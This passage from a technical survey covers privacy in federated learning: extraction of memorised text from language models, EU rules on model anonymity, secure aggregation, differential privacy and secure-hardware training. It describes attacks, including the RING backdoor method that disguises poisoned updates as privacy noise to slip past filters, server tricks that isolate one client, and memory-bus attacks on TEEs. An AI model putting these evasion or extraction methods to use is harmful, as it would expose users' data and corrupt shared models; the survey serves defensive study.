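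The result was very different for Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion tool for email, which was trained on a much larger dataset. A canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, meaning it ranked in roughly the top thousandth of the alternatives. That was too low for the extraction methods to find it.

Federated learning can also reduce memorisation. Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, planted 90 canaries in a simulation of a small next-word model. They could extract 42 to 45 of them after ordinary training on shuffled data, but at most two after federated training, which produced a similarly accurate model. The benefit appeared when the data stayed grouped by user. When they used federated averaging on shuffled data, they could extract 56 to 58 canaries, so the averaging rule was not enough by itself.

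Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, then ran the test during live training of Gboard's Spanish model. They added 189 synthetic devices whose text included random five-word phrases. After training, they gave the model the first two words of each phrase and checked whether the rest was among its top five completions. The table shows how many of three phrases they recovered in each case.

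| Devices with the phrase | 1 copy per device | 14 copies per device | 200 copies per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers extracted no phrase that came from a single device, which is reassuring because the synthetic devices took part 10 to 100 times as often as real phones and this should have made memorisation more likely. The system also capped each model update and added noise, so the result does not show that federated learning alone is enough to prevent memorisation. The researchers ran the experiment only once and acknowledge that a cleverer attack might find more. By 2023, all of Gboard's neural next-word models had a formal privacy guarantee, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023).

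Much larger models can reproduce very long texts. The standard test, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes it, gives a model 50 tokens of known training text and checks whether it produces the next 50 (about 37 words) exactly, which is unlikely to happen by coincidence. Llama 3.1 70B produced an entire Harry Potter novel almost word for word when prompted with a short opening passage. This does not mean that a model this size would reproduce a private message, because copies and quotations of a famous book are all over the internet, while most private messages exist only once.

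Researchers disagree about how much training text newer models reveal. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, who co-wrote some of the competing measurements, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words and pools 100 outputs for each excerpt, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the text. Without a test on books the models had never seen, nobody can tell how many of the matches are coincidence. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are real extraction.

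The 50-token standard is less suitable for private data because a phone number or a diagnosis is much shorter, so a model could reveal one and still pass the test. Canaries avoid this problem because a model is unlikely to produce a long random number by chance. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out in its work on fine-tuning that ranking can also detect slight memorisation when the model's generated text shows none.

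### When a model counts as anonymous

EU data protection law does not cover anonymous information, so an operator has fewer obligations if its model counts as anonymous. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model does not store personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that whether a model is anonymous should be assessed case by case.

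Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that queries could produce such data, even unintentionally. Authorities decide case by case and must consider all the means the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can ask for evidence, including the results of membership inference and extraction tests.

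The opinion also considers who can access the model. A model on millions of phones should therefore undergo tougher testing than one only a company's staff can use. A low average detection rate would probably not be enough, because some people's records can be much easier to detect than others. If the model is not anonymous, the operator needs a legal basis for distributing it, and people may have rights over their data in it. Removing one person's influence from every copy would be very difficult.

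Later guidance and case law have added detail to this test without replacing it. Under guidance published in July 2025, the French authority, CNIL, expects developers to analyse whether their models fall under the law, generally including attack tests, and to document the results. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. The case did not concern AI models, but by the same reasoning, a model might count as personal data for an operator that still holds the original records and not for an ordinary phone owner.

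## Secure aggregation and differential privacy

The attacks in the last two sections target the model updates that clients send and the final model. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that protects the updates by showing the server only the sum of many clients' updates. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of what is released, so it can also protect people from anyone who receives the model. Neither replaces the other, and both make it harder to catch a client that sends a poisoned update.

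### Masks that cancel

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 2. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask: 5 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. In each pair, the client whose letter comes first adds the mask to its value, and the other subtracts the mask from its value.

| Client | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5, +3 | 12 |
| B | 7 | −5, +1 | 3 |
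| C | 2 | −3, −1 | −2 |

The server adds 12, 3 and −2 and gets 13, which is also 4 + 7 + 2. With masks this small, the server could still roughly guess each value. Real protocols therefore use arithmetic that wraps around at some large number, like the hours on a clock, and draw the masks uniformly at random from the whole range. A masked value is then equally likely to be any number in that range, whatever the client started with.

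*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a protocol for phones. Phones usually can't contact each other directly, so the server relays their messages. Diffie-Hellman key agreement, a standard method, lets two phones derive a shared secret from messages that the server can read without learning the secret. Each pair then feeds its secret into a random number generator to produce a mask as long as the model, so no phone has to send a mask to another.

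### Dropouts and collusion

If C loses its connection after agreeing on masks, the server gets 12 + 3 = 15 instead of 11, because the masks involving C, 3 and 1, no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each phone splits its masking key into shares and gives them to the other phones. Any *t* shares can rebuild the key, but *t* − 1 reveal nothing about it. When C disconnects, the remaining phones send the server their shares of C's key, and the server rebuilds C's masks and subtracts the extra 4.

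That repair exposes C's value if C was only slow. When its masked value, −2, arrives late, the server already knows C's masks and can remove them to get the original 2. To prevent this, each phone also adds a personal mask, which it splits into shares in the same way. The other phones help the server remove the personal mask of a phone that finished or rebuild the masking key of one that dropped out, but never both for the same phone. A dishonest server could try to get both by telling some phones that C had finished and others that it had not, so in the stronger version of the protocol, the phones sign the list of those that finished and check each other's signatures before sending any shares.

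A high threshold *t* makes collusion harder, because a server needs the help of *t* clients to rebuild anyone's key, but the round fails if fewer than *t* phones remain. No threshold helps if A and B tell the server their values, since 13 − 4 − 7 leaves C's 2. A server could also group one real phone with 99 fake ones. Bonawitz and colleagues guard against this with a public registry of client identities, but the protection depends on how well the registry keeps out Sybil devices.

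### The cost at scale

Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that, with 16-bit numbers, the protocol uses 1.73 times the traffic of sending updates unprotected for 1,024 users and about a million parameters, and 1.98 times for 16,384 users and about 17 million parameters. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because a phone in a round of 5,000 has to generate 4,999 masks, each as long as the model. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, by Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, describes a later version in which each client's work grows far more slowly than the number of clients.

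According to *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), Google has used two generations of such protocols at scale, but they spread less widely than they might have because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages. Google's Willow protocol, from 2025, needs only one message from each ordinary client. It uses a kind of encryption in which adding the encrypted values also adds the keys. In a simplified version, A, B and C hide the values 4, 7 and 2 by adding the keys 20, 31 and 9, and send 24, 38 and 11. The server adds these to get 73. A committee helps it learn that the keys total 60, without revealing any single key, and the server subtracts 60 from 73 to get 13, the sum of the original values.

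Gascón and Raykova describe a one-message secure aggregation system for SafetyCore, the Android service behind on-device warnings about unwanted content. Google wants to measure the warnings' accuracy without seeing what triggered them. The system adds privacy noise to the total and runs inside a trusted execution environment, so a flaw in the hardware alone would not expose anyone's data.

In Willow, the committee's work grows in proportion to the number of clients. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) reduced this to logarithmic growth in *WillowFold*, which supports 8 million clients with a proof smaller than 60 kilobytes that a committee member can check in under a second. They also found and closed a gap in Willow's security proof, which had not ruled out an attacker submitting encrypted values related to someone else's.

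Counting how often a warning was right takes one sum, while training a model takes hundreds or thousands. *OPA* (2024) and *NFSA* (2026), which propose rival protocols, both object that nobody has shown how to extend Willow to repeated rounds without a two-round setup. *NFSA* considers Willow better suited to one-off counts than to federated learning. Google's published use of Willow is a one-off count.

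### What the sum gives away

Masking protects the individual messages. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), a membership inference attack was right in up to 70% of the cases it flagged on clients' unprotected models, but only about half on masked models, which is no better than chance.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but their sum can still leak information. For a keyboard, Bonawitz and colleagues promise only that the server cannot tell which of the selected users typed a given word. The server may still learn that one of them did. If a rare surname has its own parameter and only one client changes it, the sum contains that client's change exactly, because all the others contribute zero. Adding more clients reduces the leakage on average, but *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) gives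 a counterexample with four clients in which the server can still distinguish between two possible updates from the fourth.

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how well a server can tell which of two candidate updates a client sent in a single round. The server follows the protocol and sees only the sum of all clients' updates. It simulates training many times on similar data to estimate how the sum of the other clients' updates normally varies. It then subtracts each candidate from the observed sum and picks the one whose remainder better fits that variation.

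The tests used 60, 70 or 90 clients per round and two small models, one with 210 parameters for census records and one with 7,850 for handwritten digits. False positive and false negative rates could both be as low as 0.5% on the census records, and were even lower on the digits. Going from 60 to 90 clients made little difference. Ngo and colleagues cite a standard by which 7% for both rates already counts as no privacy.

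The reason lies in the number of parameters. Let Δ be the distance between the two candidates, measured against the random variation in everyone else's updates. If that variation follows a bell curve, the server can get both error rates down to about 7% when Δ is 3 and 0.6% when Δ is 5. For the most different pair of updates that a length limit allows, Ngo and colleagues show that

Δ ≥ 2 · √(d / n)

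where d is the number of parameters and n the number of other clients. Bringing Δ down to 3 would take at least 3,500 other clients for the digit model and 4.4 million for a keyboard model with 10 million parameters. Sending the model in smaller pieces doesn't help, because the leaks from the pieces add up.

This is a fairly artificial worst case. The server chose the two candidates because they were easy to tell apart, and they came from different sets of local data. It would be much harder to tell whether one particular message was among a client's thousands, since that message changes the update only slightly. The attack also can't recover data that the server has not already guessed. It does show that combining a client's update with those of many other clients does not always hide it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), a later paper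 on data from several institutions, likewise treats secure aggregation as hiding the institutions' messages without limiting what the released result reveals about a donor.

A server that keeps the sums from many rounds can learn more than it could from a single round. If the updates from clients A, B and C add up to 13 in one round and those from A and B add up to 11 in the next, C's update is about 2, provided nobody's update has changed much. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) uses such sums to infer facts about a particular client's data. Like other attacks that take several rounds, this attack threatens hospitals more than phones.

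### Isolating one client through the model

An active server doesn't need many rounds. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, pointed out that the server controls what clients put into the sum, because it sends them the model they train. It can send the normal model to B and a sabotaged one to everyone else. With suitable parameters, the sabotaged model always produces a gradient of zero, so A and C correctly report 0, B reports 7, and the sum is B's own value, 7. The masks still work as designed, and the attack works as well with a million clients as with three.

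In a stealthier version, the server changes the target's model so that a couple of its millions of parameters have a non-zero gradient only if the target's data has a property the server is looking for. The other clients' models always give zero gradients for those parameters and otherwise train normally. The server can then tell from the sum whether the target's data has the property.

Clients could block both attacks by making sure they all have the same model. For example, they could mix a fingerprint of the model into their masks, so that the masks cancel only if the fingerprints match. But this doesn't help if the server sends everyone the same altered model, such as one with the adjusted biases described in the section on gradient inversion.

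### A limit on what an observer can learn

Differential privacy starts from two neighbouring datasets, which differ in at most one record. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training with added noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set A of possible results,

P[M(D₁) is in A] ≤ exp(ε) · P[M(D₂) is in A] + δ

With δ = 0, no result can be more than exp(ε) times as likely with a record as without it. An observer who starts with even odds that the record was in the data can therefore reach odds of at most exp(ε) to 1, which is a confidence of

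exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε))

For ε = 1 that is 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. The table also shows an observer who starts at 0.2%, as in the membership example in the previous section.

| ε | Highest confidence, starting at 50% | Highest confidence, starting at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.22% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.54% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 98% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee allows an attacker to become nearly certain that a record was in the data, even if that had seemed very unlikely. Real attackers may not become that certain, because the limit has to hold for every possible dataset and for an observer who knows every other record, and few attackers know that much. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) analyses why large values of ε often still protect people in practice. A model trained with ε = 10 may well be safe,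 but the operator needs attack tests to support that, because the guarantee is too weak to show it.

δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. It has to be far below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published one record at random from a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million, although it exposes somebody every time.

Privacy losses also add up. Ten results from the same data, each with ε = 1 and δ = 0, have a combined guarantee of only ε = 10. An operator that retrains on old data for every release has to count the losses from all of them.

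### Clipping, noise and who adds it

Training can meet the definition by clipping each example's gradient and then adding noise. Suppose three messages give gradients of −8, −2 and +1 for a single parameter, and the clipping limit C is 2. Clipping changes them to −2, −2 and +1, which sum to −3. Removing any one message now changes the sum by at most 2. Training then adds bell-curve noise to the sum, with a standard deviation proportional to C, say 2, and divides the result by the number of messages.

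Noise of that size can easily obscure a sum of −3. With 1,000 messages, it shifts the average by only about 0.002, so large fleets can have much stronger privacy than small ones at the same accuracy. Clipping also distorts the average. Here it changed the average from −3 to −1, entirely by shrinking the message with the most unusual gradient.

Noise can be added at different places. Suppose 10,000 clients take part and the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of σ. The variances of independent noise add, so 10,000 equal contributions have a combined standard deviation 100 times that of one, and each client would need to add noise with a standard deviation of σ/100.

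| Version | Who adds the noise | Noise in the sum | What clients have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server, once | σ | The server, which handles their data or the exact sum |
| Local | Each client, enough to cover its own update | 100σ | Only their own device |
| Distributed | Each client, σ/100 | σ | The secure aggregation, and the other clients to add their part |

Local noise gives the best protection against the operator, but *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) notes that it greatly reduces the model's usefulness. The distributed version avoids most of that loss because each client can add just a little noise when the server never sees its update alone. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) calls the combination stronger than either technique alone. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers,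 so *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) describes a method in which clients round their updates and add whole-number noise, and shows that the combined noise behaves almost exactly as the theory requires. If a quarter of the clients drop out or cheat by adding none, the noise falls to about 87% of its planned size, so a careful operator has each client add some extra.

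The distributed version also rules out some of the best recent methods, which coordinate noise from one round to the next. Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues explain in *Secure Stateful Aggregation* that this gives more accurate models than fresh noise each round. Ordinary secure aggregation has no good way to produce coordinated noise without a trusted server, and they propose a protocol that can.

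### One record or one person

Differential privacy protects whatever unit the neighbouring datasets differ in. If that unit is one message, ε = 1 caps an observer's confidence about one message at 73%. For someone who contributed ten messages, the guarantee for all ten together is only ε = 10, and a keyboard user may contribute thousands.

To protect a person, the operator must define neighbouring datasets as differing in everything that person supplied. In federated learning, that usually means clipping each client's whole model update instead of the gradient for each message. This requires more noise for the same ε, because a whole update can change the model more than one message can. It also protects clients rather than people, so someone with a phone and a tablet may count as two clients. When each client is a hospital, protecting the whole client takes so much noise that a small group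 of hospitals may prefer to protect individual patients, which works only if they group each patient's records together. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator states whether it applies to messages, clients or patients.

### Privacy that also hides attackers

Nearly all the filters in the section on malicious updates require inspecting each client's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. The masks do not stop a poisoned update. If C is an attacker and sends 200 instead of 2, the server gets 211 and cannot tell which client was responsible.

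The clipping and noise used in differential privacy also weaken backdoors, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that attackers can exploit the noise. They studied local differential privacy, in which each client adds noise to its own update before the server filters the updates. Adding the required noise makes an attacker hard to spot but weakens the backdoor, whereas an attacker who skips it to keep the backdoor strong stands out.

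The RING attack gets around this with masks that cancel, much like those in secure aggregation. Each hijacked client draws random noise and subtracts the group's average from it. If three clients draw 6, −1 and 4, the average is 3, which leaves 3, −4 and 1, and these add up to zero. If each client wants to shift a parameter by 2, they send 5, −2 and 3. Each of these looks like an honest noisy update, but they add up to 6, the full effect of all three attackers with no noise.

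In the main tests, 30 of 120 clients took part in each round and a fifth were malicious. Averaged over six filters and four datasets, the backdoor worked 90.3% of the time, compared with 57.5% when attackers added the proper noise and 51.9% when they skipped it. The results for handwritten digits show what hides the attack. With ten digits, a rate near 10% is about what chance would give.

| Filter | Proper noise, ε = 5 | No noise, ε = 5 | RING, ε = 5 | RING, ε = 10 |
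|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 77% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| FLAME | 69% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| MESAS | 80% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| FLShield | 82% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 5, Krum kept 97% of RING's malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones. Weakening privacy to ε = 10 reduced the noise that honest clients added, which let three of the filters detect the attackers again.

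The text results are less convincing than the digit results. The model classified tweets as positive or negative with only about 55% to 66% accuracy, when guessing would give about 50%. The simpler attacks also worked almost every time against most filters on this task, so RING could improve on them only slightly.

RING also needs several attackers in the same round, and they must exchange messages before the deadline. With two attackers, the noise they add is exactly opposite, and MESAS cut the success rate on the digits to 4%. With four, the success rate rose to 93%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control 0.01% of a phone fleet. At that share, four or more hijacked phones would appear in about 0.2% of rounds of 5,000 phones, and they would then supply less than a thousandth of the average. The attack is more plausible where an operator lets in many Sybil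 devices or selects participants from a small population.

Li and colleagues found no defense against RING without drawbacks. Extra noise from the server cut RING's success from nearly 100% to 42%, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 88% to 11%. A strict deadline could exclude attackers who need time to coordinate, but only if all honest devices are equally fast. Dropping updates at random hurt the model more than the attack. If only the server adds noise, and does so after filtering, RING has no client noise to imitate, but clients have to trust the server with their exact updates. Attackers don't need RING under secure aggregation, because nobody inspects individual updates.

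### Checking updates without seeing them

Cryptography can partly resolve the conflict between hiding updates and checking them. In systems such as ACORN and EIFFeL, each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update meets some condition, such as a length limit, without revealing anything else about the update. A length limit stops an attacker who sends an oversized update, but not one who stays under the limit. Comparing clients' updates with each other, as Krum does, requires much more than a length check.

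*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that runs such comparisons on encrypted updates. The system needs at least two servers and uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on numbers while they stay encrypted. No server can decrypt anything without the others, so the updates stay private unless all the servers collude.

Sorting and comparing encrypted numbers is very slow, so PRoVEFL sorts and compares disguised values that have been decrypted. The updates are multiplied by a secret random number before the servers calculate with them, and the servers jointly decrypt only the disguised results. Suppose Krum's scores for three clients are 0.01, 0.02 and 4,800, and the disguise multiplies them by 7. The servers see 0.07, 0.14 and 33,600. They can pick the lowest score without knowing its true size, but they also see that the third client's score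 is hundreds of thousands of times higher than the others, which reveals some information about which clients are unusual.

Kasyap and colleagues implemented Krum, the trimmed mean, FLTrust, MESAS and a length limit this way in their system, PRoVEFL. Clients can also verify that the servers applied the chosen rule correctly, as long as one server is honest. PRoVEFL ran up to 100 times faster than Prio and up to 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that also split trust between servers. Both of those systems also do a lot of cryptography, so the speed-up doesn't bring PRoVEFL close to the speed of plain averaging.

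The requirement for an honest server is the hardest to meet. If one company runs both servers, its customers must still trust that company. In a group of hospitals, two members could each run a server, but a phone maker would need an independent partner willing to process every round of training.

Encryption also doesn't change how well the filters detect malicious updates. It hides the updates but doesn't limit what the finished model reveals, so the operator would still want differential privacy, which adds noise. If clients add the noise themselves, the RING attack can disguise malicious updates as noisy ones, and it evaded both Krum and MESAS at ε = 5. The servers could instead filter the encrypted updates first and then add noise to the total, so attackers would have no client noise to imitate. Clients would then have to trust the servers to add the noise as well as to keep their updates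 secret.

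## Training on encrypted uploads inside secure hardware

A server that adds privacy noise for its clients could leave the noise out. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a client check which program the server will run, including the step that adds noise, before sending any data. Google now trains Gboard models in TEEs. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it, instead of keeping it and sending model updates as they did before.

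### Isolation and attestation

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines, and whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of all of them. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor can't access, and blocks attempts to change that memory from outside. Google's system uses TEEs from AMD (SEV-SNP) and Intel (TDX).

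A phone also needs evidence that it is sending its data to such a machine, and evidence of which software is running there. Attestation provides both. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of its software, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a line of code. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs the report with a secret key that traces back to the chipmaker. The phone, or a service acting for it, compares the fingerprint with that of software it has reason to accept.

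*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the result as a separation between the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it and the person whose data it processes. Attestation only identifies the program, so someone still has to read the code to check what it does with the data. A program that published every user's messages would also get a valid attestation report.

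### From the phone to the trained model

In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, training goes through these steps:

1. An engineer writes the training program and places it in an access policy, together with the fingerprints of the software that will run it. Google publishes the policy in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. It checks that the log contains both the key service's software and the access policy.
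3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. A server TEE asks for the decryption key. The key service checks the attestation report and hands over the key only if the software matches the policy.
5. The approved program trains the model, sharing the work with other TEEs after checking their reports. It outputs only model checkpoints with noise added.
6. The key service erases the keys when they expire, for example after 30 days, and the uploads become unreadable.

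The log stops the operator from secretly showing one policy to most phones and a different one to a chosen victim. In the paper's sample policy, the program won't run if its calculated privacy loss exceeds a fixed maximum, which anyone can read in the log. At run time, engineers can still load settings and even secret code that processes each user's data separately. Such code doesn't weaken the limit on what the output reveals, because the program adds noise afterwards, but auditors can't see what the code does.

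Google had already used this approach for a simpler task, finding words that Gboard's dictionary lacked. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Under the earlier method, the guarantee against a server that looked at individual uploads was weaker, at ε = 10 per device per day. The new guarantee is ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week, so an observer who starts with even odds about one device's data can become at most 75% confident.

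### What users, operators and auditors can check

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone uploads | Model updates | Encrypted training data |
| User | Could opt out, and with much effort could inspect the app for protections such as secure aggregation; could not check the server | Can opt out; the phone can check before uploading which programs may ever process the data |
| Operator | Could read the uploads, unless secure aggregation showed it only their sum | Sees the approved outputs, and which uploads each round uses, but not their contents |
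| Outside auditor | Could inspect the app but not the server's program | Can read the server's program and rebuild the surrounding software from source to check its fingerprint, without owning a phone in the fleet |

The new system provides much more evidence about the server, but a hardware failure would expose the text itself, a risk Avent and colleagues warned of in 2019.

The phone's checks also share a weakness with the checks for altered models described earlier, because a dishonest operator could ship an app without them. Researchers could discover this by inspecting the app, much as they could in the old system. This weakness is inferred from the design, and Google has not reported it. Outsiders also cannot confirm that keys expire on time. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), which describes the key service in detail,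 calls its enforcement of time limits "best-effort".

### Measured gains

In the Japanese-language run described in the first section, the old system used fewer than a quarter of the available phones. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Phones rarely failed partway through, because preparing an upload takes far less work than training. Most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data.

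Having all the uploads in advance also lets the program decide when to use each one. One English-language model trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 devices in each, so it used uploads 32.5 million times. With 11.8 million uploads available, that is an average of about 2.75 uses each, so no device needs to take part more than three times.

| English model after 5,000 rounds | Old system | New system |
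|---|---|---|
| Most rounds any one device took part in | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two contributions from a device | 561 | 1,822 |
| Relative noise needed for the same privacy loss | 9.54 | 5.16 |

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new system's best model matched the production model on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. It took three weeks to train, compared with two months for the production model. Its privacy loss was 0.215, compared with 0.641, on the zCDP scale, which suits training with Gaussian noise.

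According to the paper's summary, the new system also improves accuracy. But in the live test, usability was equal and privacy was stronger. Google could presumably have traded some of that added privacy for accuracy by adding less noise. Daly and colleagues tried only one configuration per model, so better settings may exist.

A threefold cut in zCDP is a smaller cut in ε. The standard conversion, with ρ for the zCDP value, is

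ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in ten billion, ε falls from 8.3 to 4.7. For an observer who starts out 0.2% sure, as in the membership example, the highest possible confidence drops from about 89% to 18%. But an observer who starts at even odds could still become 99% sure in the worst case.

### A failure in round 206

Restarting a crashed training run carelessly can leak data. Suppose a program adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to a true sum of −3, as in the clipping example. One output reveals little about the sum. But if each restart repeated that step with fresh noise, a dishonest operator could crash the program on purpose and average the outputs. The average of 100 outputs would have a standard deviation of only 0.2, which is small enough to reveal the true sum.

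Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, outputs a noisy checkpoint every ten rounds, and saves encrypted recovery information after every round. If it fails in round 206, a new TEE may resume from the information saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. The program has output nothing since round 200, so repeating the later rounds reveals nothing extra. The TEE will not resume from round 195, because the program would then produce the round 200 checkpoint a second time with different noise.

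The refusal depends on a reliable record of the last output. The key service stores that record alongside the decryption keys and updates it in the same step that lets an output leave the TEE. According to Cheu and colleagues, an operator who wiped the record by restarting the whole service would destroy the keys too.

### Attacks with physical access

All these guarantees assume that the processor keeps its secrets and signs only true reports. Researchers have broken both assumptions on server hardware.

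Chipmakers gave up some protections of earlier, smaller TEEs in order to encrypt the very large memories of servers. The same data written to the same place in memory now always encrypts to the same result, and the processor cannot tell whether the data it reads is current. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that exploits this repetition. They put a device between a memory module and the server, recorded the encrypted traffic, and matched repeated patterns to work out secret keys. Hobbyists could build the equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). The attacker must also control the server's operating system.

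On Intel machines with fully trusted status, the researchers extracted a key that let them forge attestation reports for software running without any protection. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. Their targets included blockchain services and a tool for hosting a chatbot, but they did not attack Google's system. If someone used a machine with a chip that Google's key service accepts to forge a report, though, the service would presumably release the decryption keys.

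Two related attacks interfere with memory instead of only observing it. Battering RAM, from 2025, needs a $50 device and works on older DDR4 memory (The Hacker News, 2025). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to the DDR5 memory of current servers with $159 worth of parts. The device drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel TDX, this let the researchers forge the fingerprint in an attestation report. The effect on AMD's version was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

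Someone can install the DDRop device in minutes and then run the attack entirely in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre technicians, people who handle the hardware in transit, and authorities who compel access as possible attackers. Such attackers matter because TEEs are supposed to protect data from the company that runs the server, whose staff can open the case, even though most security planning focuses on remote criminals.

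The chipmakers consider such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned mitigation for TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop. Schneier objects that secure enclaves exist to stop exactly this threat. The chipmakers documented the limit in advance, so services that promise more protection than the hardware provides are partly at fault.

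A fix for current chips looks unlikely, since Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption with a microcode patch. Some services now check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular chips. Those measures help protect users from a stranger running a machine at home, but much less from the data centre's owner.

### Software attacks and the 2026 fixes

AMD's threat model covers software-only attacks, and AMD has been fixing them. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed in *FABRICKED* that a malicious host could mislead AMD's security processor during start-up, read and change protected memory, and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time and needed no physical access.

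In November 2026, researchers published two more attacks. Mior, which takes control of the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and an attached device such as a graphics card, let a malicious virtual machine present the fingerprint of a harmless one. In tests on a single processor, it gave the attackers access to protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD's fixes are dated 12 August, but the company planned to give server makers the firmware containing them in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Server owners then have to install it.

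Google's access policies can set a minimum security version for the AMD hardware. Raising that minimum should stop the key service from trusting machines without the fixes, so a phone user need not rely on every server being patched. Raising it cannot protect against a flaw that nobody has reported yet. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that in December 2025 the company patched a physical attack it considered out of scope, so AMD may still fix attacks it labels that way.

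### The limits Google states

Cheu and colleagues assume that the chipmaker and the operator do not collude. They also say that their system does not yet protect against side channels, which are clues such as a program's running time, the length of an encrypted message, or the parts of memory the program uses. SNPeek, a research toolkit, measures such leaks on AMD hardware. Cheu co-authored it, so Google's engineers are studying the weakness themselves. In its *SNPeek* notice, AMD again classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and points to new features in its latest processors.

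False uploads can threaten privacy as well. Suppose a program estimates how many categories a typical user contributes to by sorting the counts from 100 uploads and taking the 83rd. An attacker who wants to know whether Alice contributes to one category or two can submit 82 false uploads that contribute to one and 17 that contribute to two. The 83rd value is then Alice's. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the approved program itself reveals the value. Google therefore adds noise to this preliminary calculation too.

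### Apple's and Meta's designs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing use TEEs or similar protected servers to answer requests that are too demanding for a phone, such as summarising messages. They run a finished model on one user's data, whereas Google's keyboard system trains a model on data from millions of users. Meta's training system, Papaya, lies between Google's old and new designs. Phones keep the raw data and compute the gradients, which a server TEE then combines. A failure of the secure hardware would expose less than in Google's new design, but the phones still have to do the training.

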